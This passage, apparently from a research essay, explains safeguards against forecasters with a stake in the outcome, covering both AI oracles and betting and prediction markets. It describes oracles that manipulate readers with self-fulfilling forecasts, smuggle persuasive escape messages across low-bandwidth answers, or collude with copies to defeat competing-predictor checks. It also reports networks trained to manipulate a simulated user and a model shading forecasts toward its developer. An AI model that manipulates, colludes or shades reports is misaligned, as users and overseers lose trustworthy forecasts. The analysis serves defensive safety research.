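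A predictor without goals could still pass on other people's biases, as the models that copied analysts' ratings did. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the predictor to treat a statement in its data as evidence that someone made it, and to infer separately whether it is true.

Critics doubt that training on stored data reliably produces a system without goals. One predictor might estimate what would happen if nobody read its answer, while another might choose the answer that will be most accurate once people have read it. The two give identical answers to stored questions, so their accuracy in training gives no basis for favouring either. They differ only when people start using them, and then the second may give a self-fulfilling prophecy.

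*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a predictor that ignores its own effects as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default. It finds no known training method that makes such a predictor more likely. To be safe, the predictor would also have to ignore what its answer reveals about things the answer doesn't cause. For example, if copies of a system are answering the same question elsewhere, each could treat its own answer as evidence of what the others will say, and pick the answer it would like them all to give.

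The training argument shows that the developer isn't rewarding the system for manipulating anyone. That is an advantage over training on approval or profit, but it doesn't show that the system has no goals. Yudkowsky's objection that reliably finding correct beliefs is itself a goal applies here too.

Even a predictor with no goals would have to choose between 10% and 90% in Heitzig's startup example, where either forecast would come true.

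### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle*, from Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on safe oracles, deals with this problem by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Each question goes through the following steps.

1. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer permanently. Suppose it does this 1% of the time.
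3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

The oracle earns something only when its answer has no readers, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

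Suppose a startup has a 60% chance of success if nobody reads a forecast. If investors read a forecast of *q*, its chance becomes 0.3 + 0.6*q*. An ordinary oracle scored by a quadratic rule gets its best expected score by reporting 100%, because the startup then succeeds 90% of the time and is easy to predict. The counterfactual oracle reports 60%, the startup's chance if nobody reads the forecast.

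| | Report | Chance of success once investors have read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | 100% | 90% |
| Honest fixed point | 75% | 75% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 60% | 66% |

The counterfactual oracle's answer is six percentage points too low once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its forecasts were wrong when published. A company that would have made 6 without publicity made 7.8 after the network's forecast of 6 was published, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

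Whether this error matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An official who asks about a bank run wants to know how likely it is if nobody acts, which is what the counterfactual oracle estimates. An investor who wants to know what will happen after everyone reads the forecast needs a different estimate.

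The design produces scores slowly because only hidden answers are scored. With 1% of answers hidden, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Hiding half of them would reduce that to 2,000 questions, but people would lose half of the answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world, so that people can read every real one. But then the prediction depends on how well the model represents a world without the answer, and there are no real cases with hidden answers to check it against directly.

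The counterfactual method doesn't depend on a system that pursues rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), a program that only learns to continue sequences can replace the reward-seeking oracle, so the method could be combined with a predictor that has no goals.

The method can fail in several ways. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Two companies could cause the same problem by accident if they hid their oracles' answers at different times. The automated scorer must also be able to find the true outcome. To score a hidden answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment without having seen the answer. If people rely on a forecast every day, hiding it could alarm them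 and change the outcome.

For a forecaster with an outside payoff, the most important condition is that it receives no reward when people read its answer. Suppose the oracle in the startup example also gains 0.1 whenever the startup succeeds. If it raises its report from 60% to 100%, the chance of success rises from 66% to 90% in the 99% of cases where investors read the report, which adds about 0.024 to the oracle's expected payoff. The worse forecast lowers its expected score by only 0.0016, because just 1% of answers are scored. The counterfactual design keeps the score from giving the oracle a stake in the outcome, but with so few answers scored, the score does little to offset any other stake.

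### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* gives answers that people always read, but it can choose them only from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". The short list is meant to stop a very capable system from writing a message that persuades someone to release it. The system must also maximize only its reward for the current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across several answers that each look harmless.

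Two oracles could collude in the same way. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten binary digits, and the developers ask each oracle for five. If the developers can't check the first five digits until they have the other five, the ten digits together could form a message that neither oracle could have sent alone.

An oracle's answer can be difficult to score when people act on it. If an oracle recommends a research project and people fund only that one, nobody learns whether another would have been better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results.

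Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers can exclude dangerous messages, but it does little about ordinary shading, because the oracle still has reasons to prefer one permitted answer over another. Suppose an oracle can report only multiples of 10%, and an audience gain would otherwise make it add three percentage points to every forecast. Its best choice is the multiple of 10% nearest to its belief plus three points. Compared with honest rounding, this raises about three forecasts in ten by ten points and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average distortion is still three points.

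### Barring people with a stake

Sports organizations ban many people from betting because those people can affect results. The English Football Association forbids professional players to bet on football anywhere in the world. In 2024 the NBA banned Jontay Porter for life after finding that he had given bettors information about his health and limited his playing time to help bets win. Other rules limit the size of the stake. In November 2025, after prosecutors accused two Cleveland pitchers of throwing particular pitches for bettors, Major League Baseball announced that its betting partners would cap bets on individual pitches at $200.

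Prediction markets raise the same problem for a much wider range of people. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account made more than $400,000 from bets that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, some of them placed shortly before American forces captured him. Representative Ritchie Torres responded with a bill to stop federal officials from making such trades. The next month, Kalshi announced that it had penalized an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast for trading on markets about the star's videos, and a candidate for governor of California for betting on his own race.

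The candidate could affect the event, so his bet gave him a reason to change how he campaigned. The video employee mainly had information that other traders lacked. A ban on informed traders protects the people who would lose money to them, but it also keeps their information out of the price. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast therefore has the strongest reason to ban traders when they can influence the event.

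The AI counterpart is to prohibit a company from trading on questions that its oracle answers for others. This doesn't require anyone to calculate how much the company could gain, but someone has to find its positions, including those held through other firms. The ban also can't remove the model's own preferences. If Claude favours Anthropic in forecasts about the AI industry, a user could ask another developer's model, although that model may favour its own maker.

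Some prediction markets let people with bets on an event decide what happened. Polymarket settles disputed bets through a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and people who own more tokens get more votes. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of May 2026, which found that nine accounts controlled nearly half the voting power in these disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had a bet in the disputed market. In 2025, a holder with more than a quarter of the tokens forced a "yes" on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although there was no evidence of a deal. About $7 million in bets depended on that decision.

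Banning voters with a stake in the outcome would be difficult because people can own several anonymous accounts. Gensyn, which is developing its own system, proposes letting an AI model give the first answer. The operators would fix the model and its instructions before betting opened, so later bets couldn't influence the answer. Token holders could still overturn it, but only with a large majority, which would be 95% under Gensyn's formula if the model is wrong 5% of the time.

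That rule protects well against a voter with many tokens but poorly against one with few. The table assumes that everyone else votes honestly and knows the truth.

| Share of votes held by the manipulator | Wrong results it can force under a simple majority | Wrong results it can force under a 95% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Any case the AI gets wrong, or 5% of cases |
| 60% | Any case | Any case the AI gets wrong, or 5% of cases |

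Someone with 10% of the votes can't overturn a correct answer under either rule, but under the 95% rule they can stop everyone else from correcting a wrong one. If the model makes predictable mistakes, they could look for them in advance and bet accordingly. Gensyn recommends testing candidate models on questions with known answers to find such mistakes.

A neutral judge also needs evidence that is free from tampering. In April 2026 a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the reading from a single airport sensor, which disagreed with every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities began investigating whether someone had heated the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

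## Safeguards that make a false report costly

Bookmakers seldom shade their odds by more than two or three percentage points, partly because customers can bet on the other side. This check works even when nobody can remove the bookmaker's stake. Some proposals for AI oracles are meant to recreate it by letting one predictor profit from another's false report.

### Betting against a wrong price

The safest way to exploit a wrong price is *arbitrage*, which means betting on every outcome at different firms for a certain profit. This was possible in the earlier example, where two bookmakers each offered odds of 2.02 on a different player. The customer needs no opinion about who will win, but the two prices have to differ by enough to overcome both firms' margins. If both firms shade their odds in the same direction, arbitrage may be impossible, and then only someone willing to risk money on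 their own estimate can exploit the error.

Betting exchanges create more opportunities for arbitrage, because their customers can bet against an outcome as well as on it. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, by Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, cites a 2013 study by Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch of 12,782 European football matches. Arbitrage between ordinary bookmakers was possible in 0.8% of the matches. When the researchers added prices from Betfair, an exchange, the figure rose to 19.2%. The profit came almost entirely from the bets with bookmakers, so the bookmakers' prices were usually the wrong ones.

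Grant and colleagues studied what happened after low-margin, mostly Asian bookmakers such as SBOBet and Pinnacle entered the European market. These firms accept bets from successful gamblers and change their odds often. In the 24 hours before a match, SBOBet changed its odds 5.4 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for the British firm Ladbrokes. Grant and colleagues call the newcomers "book-balancing", and Pinnacle says it doesn't take positions. But a firm that learns from its customers' bets would also change its odds often, so the frequent changes aren't good evidence that these firms balance their books.

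In the 2012–13 season, the researchers collected odds from both groups at nearly the same time for 2,132 matches. They found arbitrage opportunities in 545 of them, with an average profit of about 1.4%. In 84% of these, one group had the best odds on the favourite and the other had the best odds on the outsider. Bets with the traditional firms at these prices would have made about 4% on average, while bets with the newcomers would have lost nearly 5%. One traditional firm, Stan James, accounted for almost half of the opportunities, so the result partly reflects a single bookmaker's unusual prices.

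Customers could seldom have collected these profits for long, because traditional bookmakers restrict people who win. The Guardian reported in 2016 that Bet365 had raised a customer's maximum bet on the day she lost £23,000. She won £47,000 the next day, and the firm cut her maximum bet on racing to £1. That year, a British bettors' group estimated from a survey that bookmakers had closed about 20,000 accounts in six months.

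A firm that turns away skilled customers can keep offering a wrong price, perhaps as an advertisement, without losing much money. Even so, the traditional firms' odds predicted results almost as well as the newcomers' did. The traditional firms could see the newcomers' prices, which may have kept their own prices close to them.

The check is also weaker when a contract takes years to pay out. Suppose a contract that pays £1 in five years sells for 45p, and a trader knows it is worth 50p. Buying it earns about 2% a year on average, with a large risk of losing the whole stake. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, a savings account may well be the better investment, in which case the price stays wrong.

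### What it costs to move a price

A trader can correct a price only if someone will take the other side of the bet. Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* supplies an automated trader that always will. Someone who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p*₁ eventually receives

*b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the event happens, and

*b* ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] if it doesn't.

A trader's profit is their logarithmic score minus the previous trader's, with the difference multiplied by *b*, the market's liquidity. Traders therefore earn money for improving on the current forecast and lose money for making it worse.

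Suppose the liquidity is 100 and the price and true chance are both 50%. A manipulator who wants to move the price to 60% spends 22.31 on about 40.5 contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens. Those contracts are worth 20.27 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose 2.04.

| Price after the push | Money spent on contracts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.54 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 22.31 | 2.04 |
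| 70% | 51.08 | 8.72 |
| 90% | 160.94 | 51.08 |

Pushing the price from 50% to 60% is worthwhile for anyone who gains more than 2.04 from the higher price. But the next trader expects to make 2.04 by moving it back to 50%, and the manipulator then has to pay again to raise it. The push is most effective just before people read the price, when nobody has time to correct it.

A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising the liquidity. Suppose a market opens at 50%, a manipulator gains 5 for every 10 points added to the final price, and nobody trades afterwards. The manipulator does best by pushing the price to 61.8% if liquidity is 100, but only to 51.2% if it is 1,000. A heavier weight on the score had the same effect for the chatbot and the founder. The higher liquidity also raises the sponsor's maximum loss from 69 to 693.

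Manipulation might improve a market. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarizes a 2009 model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which a manipulator's losing trades increase the profits of informed traders, which gives more people a reason to become informed. But this works only if other traders can tell that the price is wrong, and a trader who sees the price jump to 60% may reasonably suspect that the buyer knew something.

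### Experiments with manipulated prices

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer tested whether bettors follow a misleading price. At racetracks, he randomly chose one of two horses with similar odds, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on it, and later cancelled them. The odds moved visibly at first, but the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Cancelling a bet automatically removes its direct effect on the odds, so the experiment shows only that too few other bettors followed Camerer's money to matter.

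Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market for *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). A share was worth 0, 40 or 100, and each trader knew one of the two incorrect values. In some sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus for a higher share price. These traders offered to pay more, but the others expected inflated offers and allowed for them, so prices were as accurate as in sessions without the bonus. This was a fairly easy test for the market, because everyone could work out which way the manipulators wanted to push the price.

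In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2008), Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf examined reported manipulation on Wall Street, where people bet on presidential elections from the 1880s to the 1940s, and suspicious trades on the exchange TradeSports in 2004. They also placed random bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 election. Prices usually moved and then quickly returned close to their old levels. But the Iowa experiment had only 15 bets in two related markets, too few to detect a small lasting effect.

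In the largest experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found that the effects of manipulation can last. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users then traded a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They raised the price by five percentage points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by five in another third and left the rest alone.

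| Time after the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Prices corrected faster in markets with more traders. After a week, they had moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-average number of traders, and 17% in the others. The correction was 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't, although this difference could be due to chance. Traders who can look up another estimate have less reason to treat the market's price as information.

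These markets were very small, and correcting their prices paid almost nothing. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where moving the price five percentage points would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, or $2 in donations. At a price of 50%, someone who reversed a $2 trade of this kind could expect to make about 10 cents for charity.

The researchers later pushed prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per trade. Prices returned somewhat faster, but a gap remained on each of the six days for which they had complete data. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in a market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi think a push there might last even longer, since it would be expensive to undo and other traders might take such a large bet seriously.

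*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Polymarket concluded that the trader was acting on a personal view of the election, and Trump won. Nobody could have told this trader apart from a manipulator with the same budget by looking at the prices alone.

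Manipulators may care most about what newspapers report. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted Polymarket's odds. They found almost 45,000 price moves of at least five points that accompanied heavy one-sided trading. Journalists quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the days after such a move. The same news could have caused both the trading and the articles, so the finding doesn't show that a manipulator could get the same increase by moving the price.

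Ibrahim and Zaki also estimate the cost of moving a price by five points and having a news article quote it. They divide the amount of trading that usually accompanies such a move by the chance of a quotation within seven days. The result is about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the press seldom quotes markets that are cheap to move. A presidential campaign could easily afford this. The money buys contracts, which keep some value, so the expected loss would be smaller.

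Safeguards also have to convince the people who use the price. *Manipulation and mistrust in prediction markets* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers made too little use of market prices when some traders were manipulators. Suspecting manipulation also led them to make worse decisions when there was none.

### Changing the result instead of the price

Traders can't correct a false price if the manipulator makes it come true. Dai and colleagues found strong evidence of this in a Polymarket contract that opened in February 2026. It paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin elsewhere in the last few seconds and push its price above where it started.

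After the contract opened, the imbalance between purchases and sales of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each period. The increase was almost four times as large when the result was in doubt as when it wasn't. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the buyers weren't acting on news.

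Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. Normally, a side with a 90% to 100% chance shortly before the end lost 1% of the time. In manipulated periods where the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary customers lost $7.6 million.

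In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had only a sixth of its former effect. The 921 accounts that met the researchers' definition in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, and made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the accounts for their profits, some of which were probably luck. The better evidence is that the bursts of late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining ones no longer changed who won.

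These traders had an outside payoff and could influence the event. The remedy was to reduce their influence, because a larger or better-informed market in the contract would not have made the Bitcoin price any harder to move.

### Two predictors paid by the difference

An oracle's advice on a decision can influence the outcome. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed why this is a problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a decision-maker chooses between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. A predictor forecasts both and receives a logarithmic score on its forecast for whichever plan the decision-maker picks.

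If the predictor reports honestly, the decision-maker picks plan A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. The predictor can raise that to −0.56 by falsely reporting 20% for plan A, which leads the decision-maker to pick plan B. The score is higher because plan B's likely failure is easier to forecast than plan A's even chance of success. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule of this general type avoids the problem if the decision-maker always picks the plan that looks best.

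*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gets around this result by using two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the decision-maker considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts, then picks the plan with the higher figure. The table shows what happens to one predictor if the other is honest.

| Report on plan A | Alone | With an honest rival |
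|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | Plan A, score −0.69 | Plan A, difference 0 |
| 20% (false) | Plan B, score −0.56 | Plan A, difference −0.22 |

Steering the decision-maker towards an easier question no longer helps, because it raises both predictors' scores equally.

The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor can't expect to do worse than its rival, whichever plan the decision-maker picks. Each predictor can therefore guarantee itself an expected difference of at least zero by being honest. The two differences always add up to zero, so both predictors must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report alone.

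Suppose one predictor overstates a bad plan and the decision-maker picks it. The other can report the truth about that plan without changing the choice, because the decision-maker goes by the more favourable forecast. It then beats the first predictor and expects a payoff above zero, so the original reports weren't an equilibrium. If a predictor understates the best plan, its rival can report the truth, get that plan chosen and win in the same way. So in every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best plan and both predictors forecast it honestly.

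The incentive to be honest is weaker for rejected plans. A predictor gains nothing by lying about them, but it also loses nothing from a small lie. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule works, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to tell the predictors which outcomes are good.

In Hudson's medical example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor gets its best score by reporting exactly 70% for them, so they don't get the care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care doesn't help, because the predictor can report 90% without it and an even higher figure with it, which makes the care look harmful. With two competing predictors, the honest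 forecasts of 90% and 20% are an equilibrium, and the patients get the care.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight possible actions. A simulated user was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts favored the outcomes it preferred, and the training let each network learn how its forecasts affected that choice. Networks trained without competition became better at forecasting the outcome of the chosen action, but after some early progress their forecasts across all the actions became much worse. The user's results also stopped improving. Networks trained on the difference in scores kept improving on all three measures.

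In a second experiment, Hudson tried to retrain networks that had already learned to manipulate the user so that they would stop. Pitting a network against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing its reward for influencing the user. Pitting two slightly different versions of the network against each other, made by randomly switching off parts of it, worked faster and better. People's reactions to an oracle in real use would be much harder to describe than this user's.

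The theory assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, and that the decision-maker will follow the rule when the forecasts disagree. A decision-maker with two predictors can instead average their forecasts, if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging still works if groups of predictors can change their reports together, because the others can then jointly expose a liar.

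The guarantee fails when a predictor has an outside payoff. Suppose one predictor wants the decision-maker to choose plan B. If it claims that plan B has a 51% chance of success, the rule will select plan B over plan A, which has an honestly reported 50% chance. Against an honest rival, the predictor expects to lose only 0.14 by lying, so any outside payoff above 0.14 makes the lie worthwhile.

### Paying an adviser in shares

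A company can also give its adviser a reason to want the best plan. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its result. They show that every payment rule under which the expert does best by being honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

Suppose a project earns £1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The company sells the expert small shares at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily. After the expert has bought 1%, the next share is priced as if the whole project were worth £100,000. After 2%, the figure is £200,000, and so on. The expert will keep buying until the price reaches what the project is worth.

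| Plan recommended | Expected earnings | Share bought | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of success | £600,000 | 6% | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 40% chance of success | £400,000 | 4% | £8,000 | £8,000 |

The expert gains more by recommending the better plan, and the company can tell from the size of the purchase how much the expert expects the project to earn.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can't also reward the expert for honest information about anything else, such as how risky the recommended plan is. If two plans had the same expected earnings but the expert earned more for predicting one, the expert would prefer that plan even if it were slightly worse. A plan that is certain to earn nothing would be the easiest to predict. With only two possible results, as in the table, this limit doesn't matter because the expected earnings also give the probability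 of success.

The result extends to several experts, and it requires that none of them profit if the project fails. Ordinary betting markets differ because sceptics can correct an optimistic price by betting against it. But an adviser who could bet against the company's project would have a reason to recommend a bad one.

Hudson objects that this method requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome. A company can use its profits, but people who ask an oracle about public health or war have no such figure. The expert must also have no larger stake elsewhere. In the table, an expert would recommend the worse plan if a supplier would pay them more than £10,000 when the company chose it.

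### Decision markets that sometimes choose at random

Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. A company opens a separate market on the success of each plan, picks the plan with the best price and cancels the bets on the others. Traders have the same incentive as Othman and Sandholm's predictor. A trader who can make money in the market for plan B may try to push down the price of plan A, knowing that the company will cancel the bets on plan A if it picks plan B.

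Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues solved this problem in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) by having the company choose partly at random. Suppose it picks the plan that looks better 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. It then divides the score for the chosen plan by the probability of choosing it. A trader's forecast for the less popular plan therefore counts only one time in 20, but the payment is 20 times as large. The trader's expected payment is the same as if the company always tested both plans, so an honest forecast is best for each.

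This requires the company to sometimes carry out a plan it believes is worse. It can make that rarer, but if the chance is 0.1%, it has to multiply the payments by 1,000. Traders who dislike risk would then have good reason to hedge. A hospital or government might also refuse to carry out a terrible plan that was chosen at random, and traders who expected this would no longer have to be honest about that plan. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the decision-maker only needs to randomize among plans it would be willing to carry out.

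### Advisers who want a particular decision

Sometimes an adviser cares about the decision itself. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes describe a city that asks experts how likely a serious storm is, then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company wants the city to spend more, while one who owns property near the planned barriers may want it to spend less.

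The paper proves that no system of payments and decision rules can guarantee the decision that honest beliefs would produce, unless the city ignores the experts altogether. As with audience gains, a tiny lie costs almost nothing in accuracy but still moves the decision. Wüthrich and colleagues show that the unavoidable error grows with

(total stakes ÷ budget for accuracy payments) × (sensitivity of the decision).

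If the city averages *n* experts' probabilities and spends *ℓ* pounds multiplied by that average, the sensitivity is roughly *ℓ*²/*n*.

Suppose *ℓ* is £100 million, so the city spends £30 million if it receives an honest report of 30%. Its only expert earns 1p for every pound the city spends, and the city also pays the expert up to £1 million under a quadratic scoring rule. The expert expects to earn the most by reporting 80%, which is 50 points too high, and the city spends £80 million. If ten experts share the same scoring budget and only one is connected to the builder, the overspend falls from £50 million to £5 million. Keeping a single expert and making the scoring budget ten times larger would have the same effect.

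Wüthrich and colleagues designed a system whose error is close to the smallest possible for certain decision rules. It concentrates the accuracy payments on the probabilities where a change in the reports would most affect the decision. Even the best system leaves some error, so it can reduce the harm from a conflict of interest but can't make the reports honest.

Bribery is easier to prevent than manipulation by an expert with a permanent stake. If a construction company bribes experts who have no stake of their own, a large enough budget for accuracy payments can stop the manipulation completely. In the model, the company promises an expert a share of whatever the city spends, so it pays the expert even for spending that would have happened anyway. With large accuracy payments, the bribe raises spending by too little to be worth its cost. An AI model that favours its own developer is more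 like the expert with a permanent stake, since nobody has to keep paying it to do so.

### Rival firms and copies of one model

Competition between bookmakers works partly because they have different owners. If Ladbrokes quotes a wrong price, Pinnacle loses nothing when customers exploit it. The firms also have different customers, whose bets give them different information. They aren't fully independent, since they can watch one another's prices, but a firm that copies a rival's mistake can lose money.

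A developer that sets two copies of one model against each other has neither advantage. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would pop when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic. Two copies would probably err in the same direction, so their answers would agree and their scores would be nearly equal. Training on later results could still correct the error, but comparing the copies would not reveal it beforehand.

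Copies could also cooperate. Suppose both predictors in the earlier example gain 0.3 if the decision-maker picks plan B, and both report 20% for plan A. The decision-maker picks plan B, their scores cancel out, and each keeps the 0.3. If one of them reported the honest 50%, it would gain 0.22 from its score but lose the 0.3, so neither has a reason to report honestly. They don't need to communicate to cooperate this way, because identical copies that reason in the same way may choose the same lie.

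Hudson's experiments don't test for this. During training, each network treated its rival's forecast as fixed, and neither had a stake in the outcome beyond its score. The experiments do suggest that differences between the predictors help, since slightly different versions lost their unwanted behavior faster than exact copies did.

Models from different developers should do better. If each is biased toward its own maker, they would often err in different directions on a question about the AI industry, and the more accurate one would win. Their makers would also have no obvious reason to protect each other. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may still share mistakes unrelated to this bias.

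The betting market's other advantage is that anyone can join. A developer that lets only its own models challenge an oracle excludes most of the people who might correct it, much as a bookmaker does when it closes winning accounts. The developer could instead open a market of Hanson's type at the oracle's probability and let anyone trade. If the oracle reported 60% when the true chance was 50%, and the liquidity was 100, the first outsider to correct it could expect to make 2.04. But on questions where the oracle has much more information than anyone else, outsiders wouldn't know which way to bet.

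## Correcting a probability that may be shaded

When readers can neither remove a forecaster's stake nor outweigh it, they can only try to infer what the forecaster believes from what it reports. This requires extra information, such as how bookmakers usually spread their margins, what other forecasters report, how earlier reports turned out, or how the forecaster answers related questions.

### Recovering probabilities from odds

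Proportional rescaling of the odds 1.80 and 2.00 gave player A a 52.6% chance, on the assumption that the bookmaker takes the same cut from both bets. Bookmakers usually take a larger cut from bets on outsiders, so this method tends to put favourites too low. Shin's method corrects for that by treating the odds as a bookmaker's defence against insiders. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, give the formula. If *b* is an outcome's implied probability, *B* is the total for all outcomes and *z* is the insiders' share of the money, the outcome's probability is

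[√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*b*²/*B*) − *z*] / [2(1 − *z*)].

The reader adjusts *z* until the probabilities add up to 1. With two outcomes, this is the same as subtracting half the margin from each implied probability, so player A gets 55.6% − 2.8% = 52.8%. The power method instead raises every implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1.

| | Odds | Proportional | Shin | Power |
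|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis: player A | 1.80 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Tennis: player B | 2.00 | 47.4% | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Football: home win | 1.50 | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.8% |
| Football: draw | 4.00 | 23.6% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Football: away win | 7.00 | 13.5% | 12.6% | 12.5% |

The choice of method hardly matters for an even match, but it changes the football favourite's probability by one or two percentage points. Koning and Zijm report that Štrumbelj (2014), in *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds*, found Shin's method more accurate than proportional rescaling for football. In their own tests, Shin's method gave unbiased probabilities for the English Premier League, but favourites in Spain's La Liga won more often than either method implied.

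These differences can affect research on shading. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the choice of method could reverse a study's conclusions about how uncertain match outcomes were. He also presented evidence against reports that bookmakers favour better-supported teams.

For someone who only wants a good forecast, a better correction method makes little difference. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared five methods on 90,014 football matches. With Bet365's odds, the typical probability given to the actual result was 36.67% under the power method and 36.65% under proportional rescaling. Their new method assumes that bookmakers balance their books, which they usually don't, but it still did best for most of the bookmakers, so a formula can work well even if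 its assumptions about bookmakers are wrong.

The best correction also depends on the bookmaker. When Goto and colleagues fitted a power to past results and then rescaled, the best power was 1.06 for Pinnacle and 1.15 for Interwetten. With those powers, the football odds in the table give the home team a 64.6% chance if Pinnacle quoted them and 66.9% if Interwetten did. The type of bet matters too. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, Whelan and Hegarty (2025) found no favourite-longshot bias to correct in the same bookmakers' handicap odds.

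All these methods correct for an average pattern, so they can't detect a bookmaker's reason for shading a particular match. Suppose the bookmaker thought the tennis match was even but quoted 1.80 on player A and 2.00 on player B because A was popular. Shin's method then gives an estimate slightly further from the bookmaker's belief than proportional rescaling does.

A range is safer than a single figure. If the bookmaker doesn't expect to lose money on either bet, it must believe A's chance is at most 55.6% and B's at most 50%. Its estimate for A therefore lies between 50% and 55.6%, a range as wide as the margin. The range can still be wrong if the bookmaker is offering generous odds to attract customers or reduce its exposure.

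### Averaging, and choosing whose odds to use

Averaging across bookmakers reduces the effect of one firm's shading. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers on 479,440 football matches. They divided one by the average odds and subtracted a constant of three to six percentage points for the bookmakers' margin. The resulting probabilities matched the frequency of results very closely.

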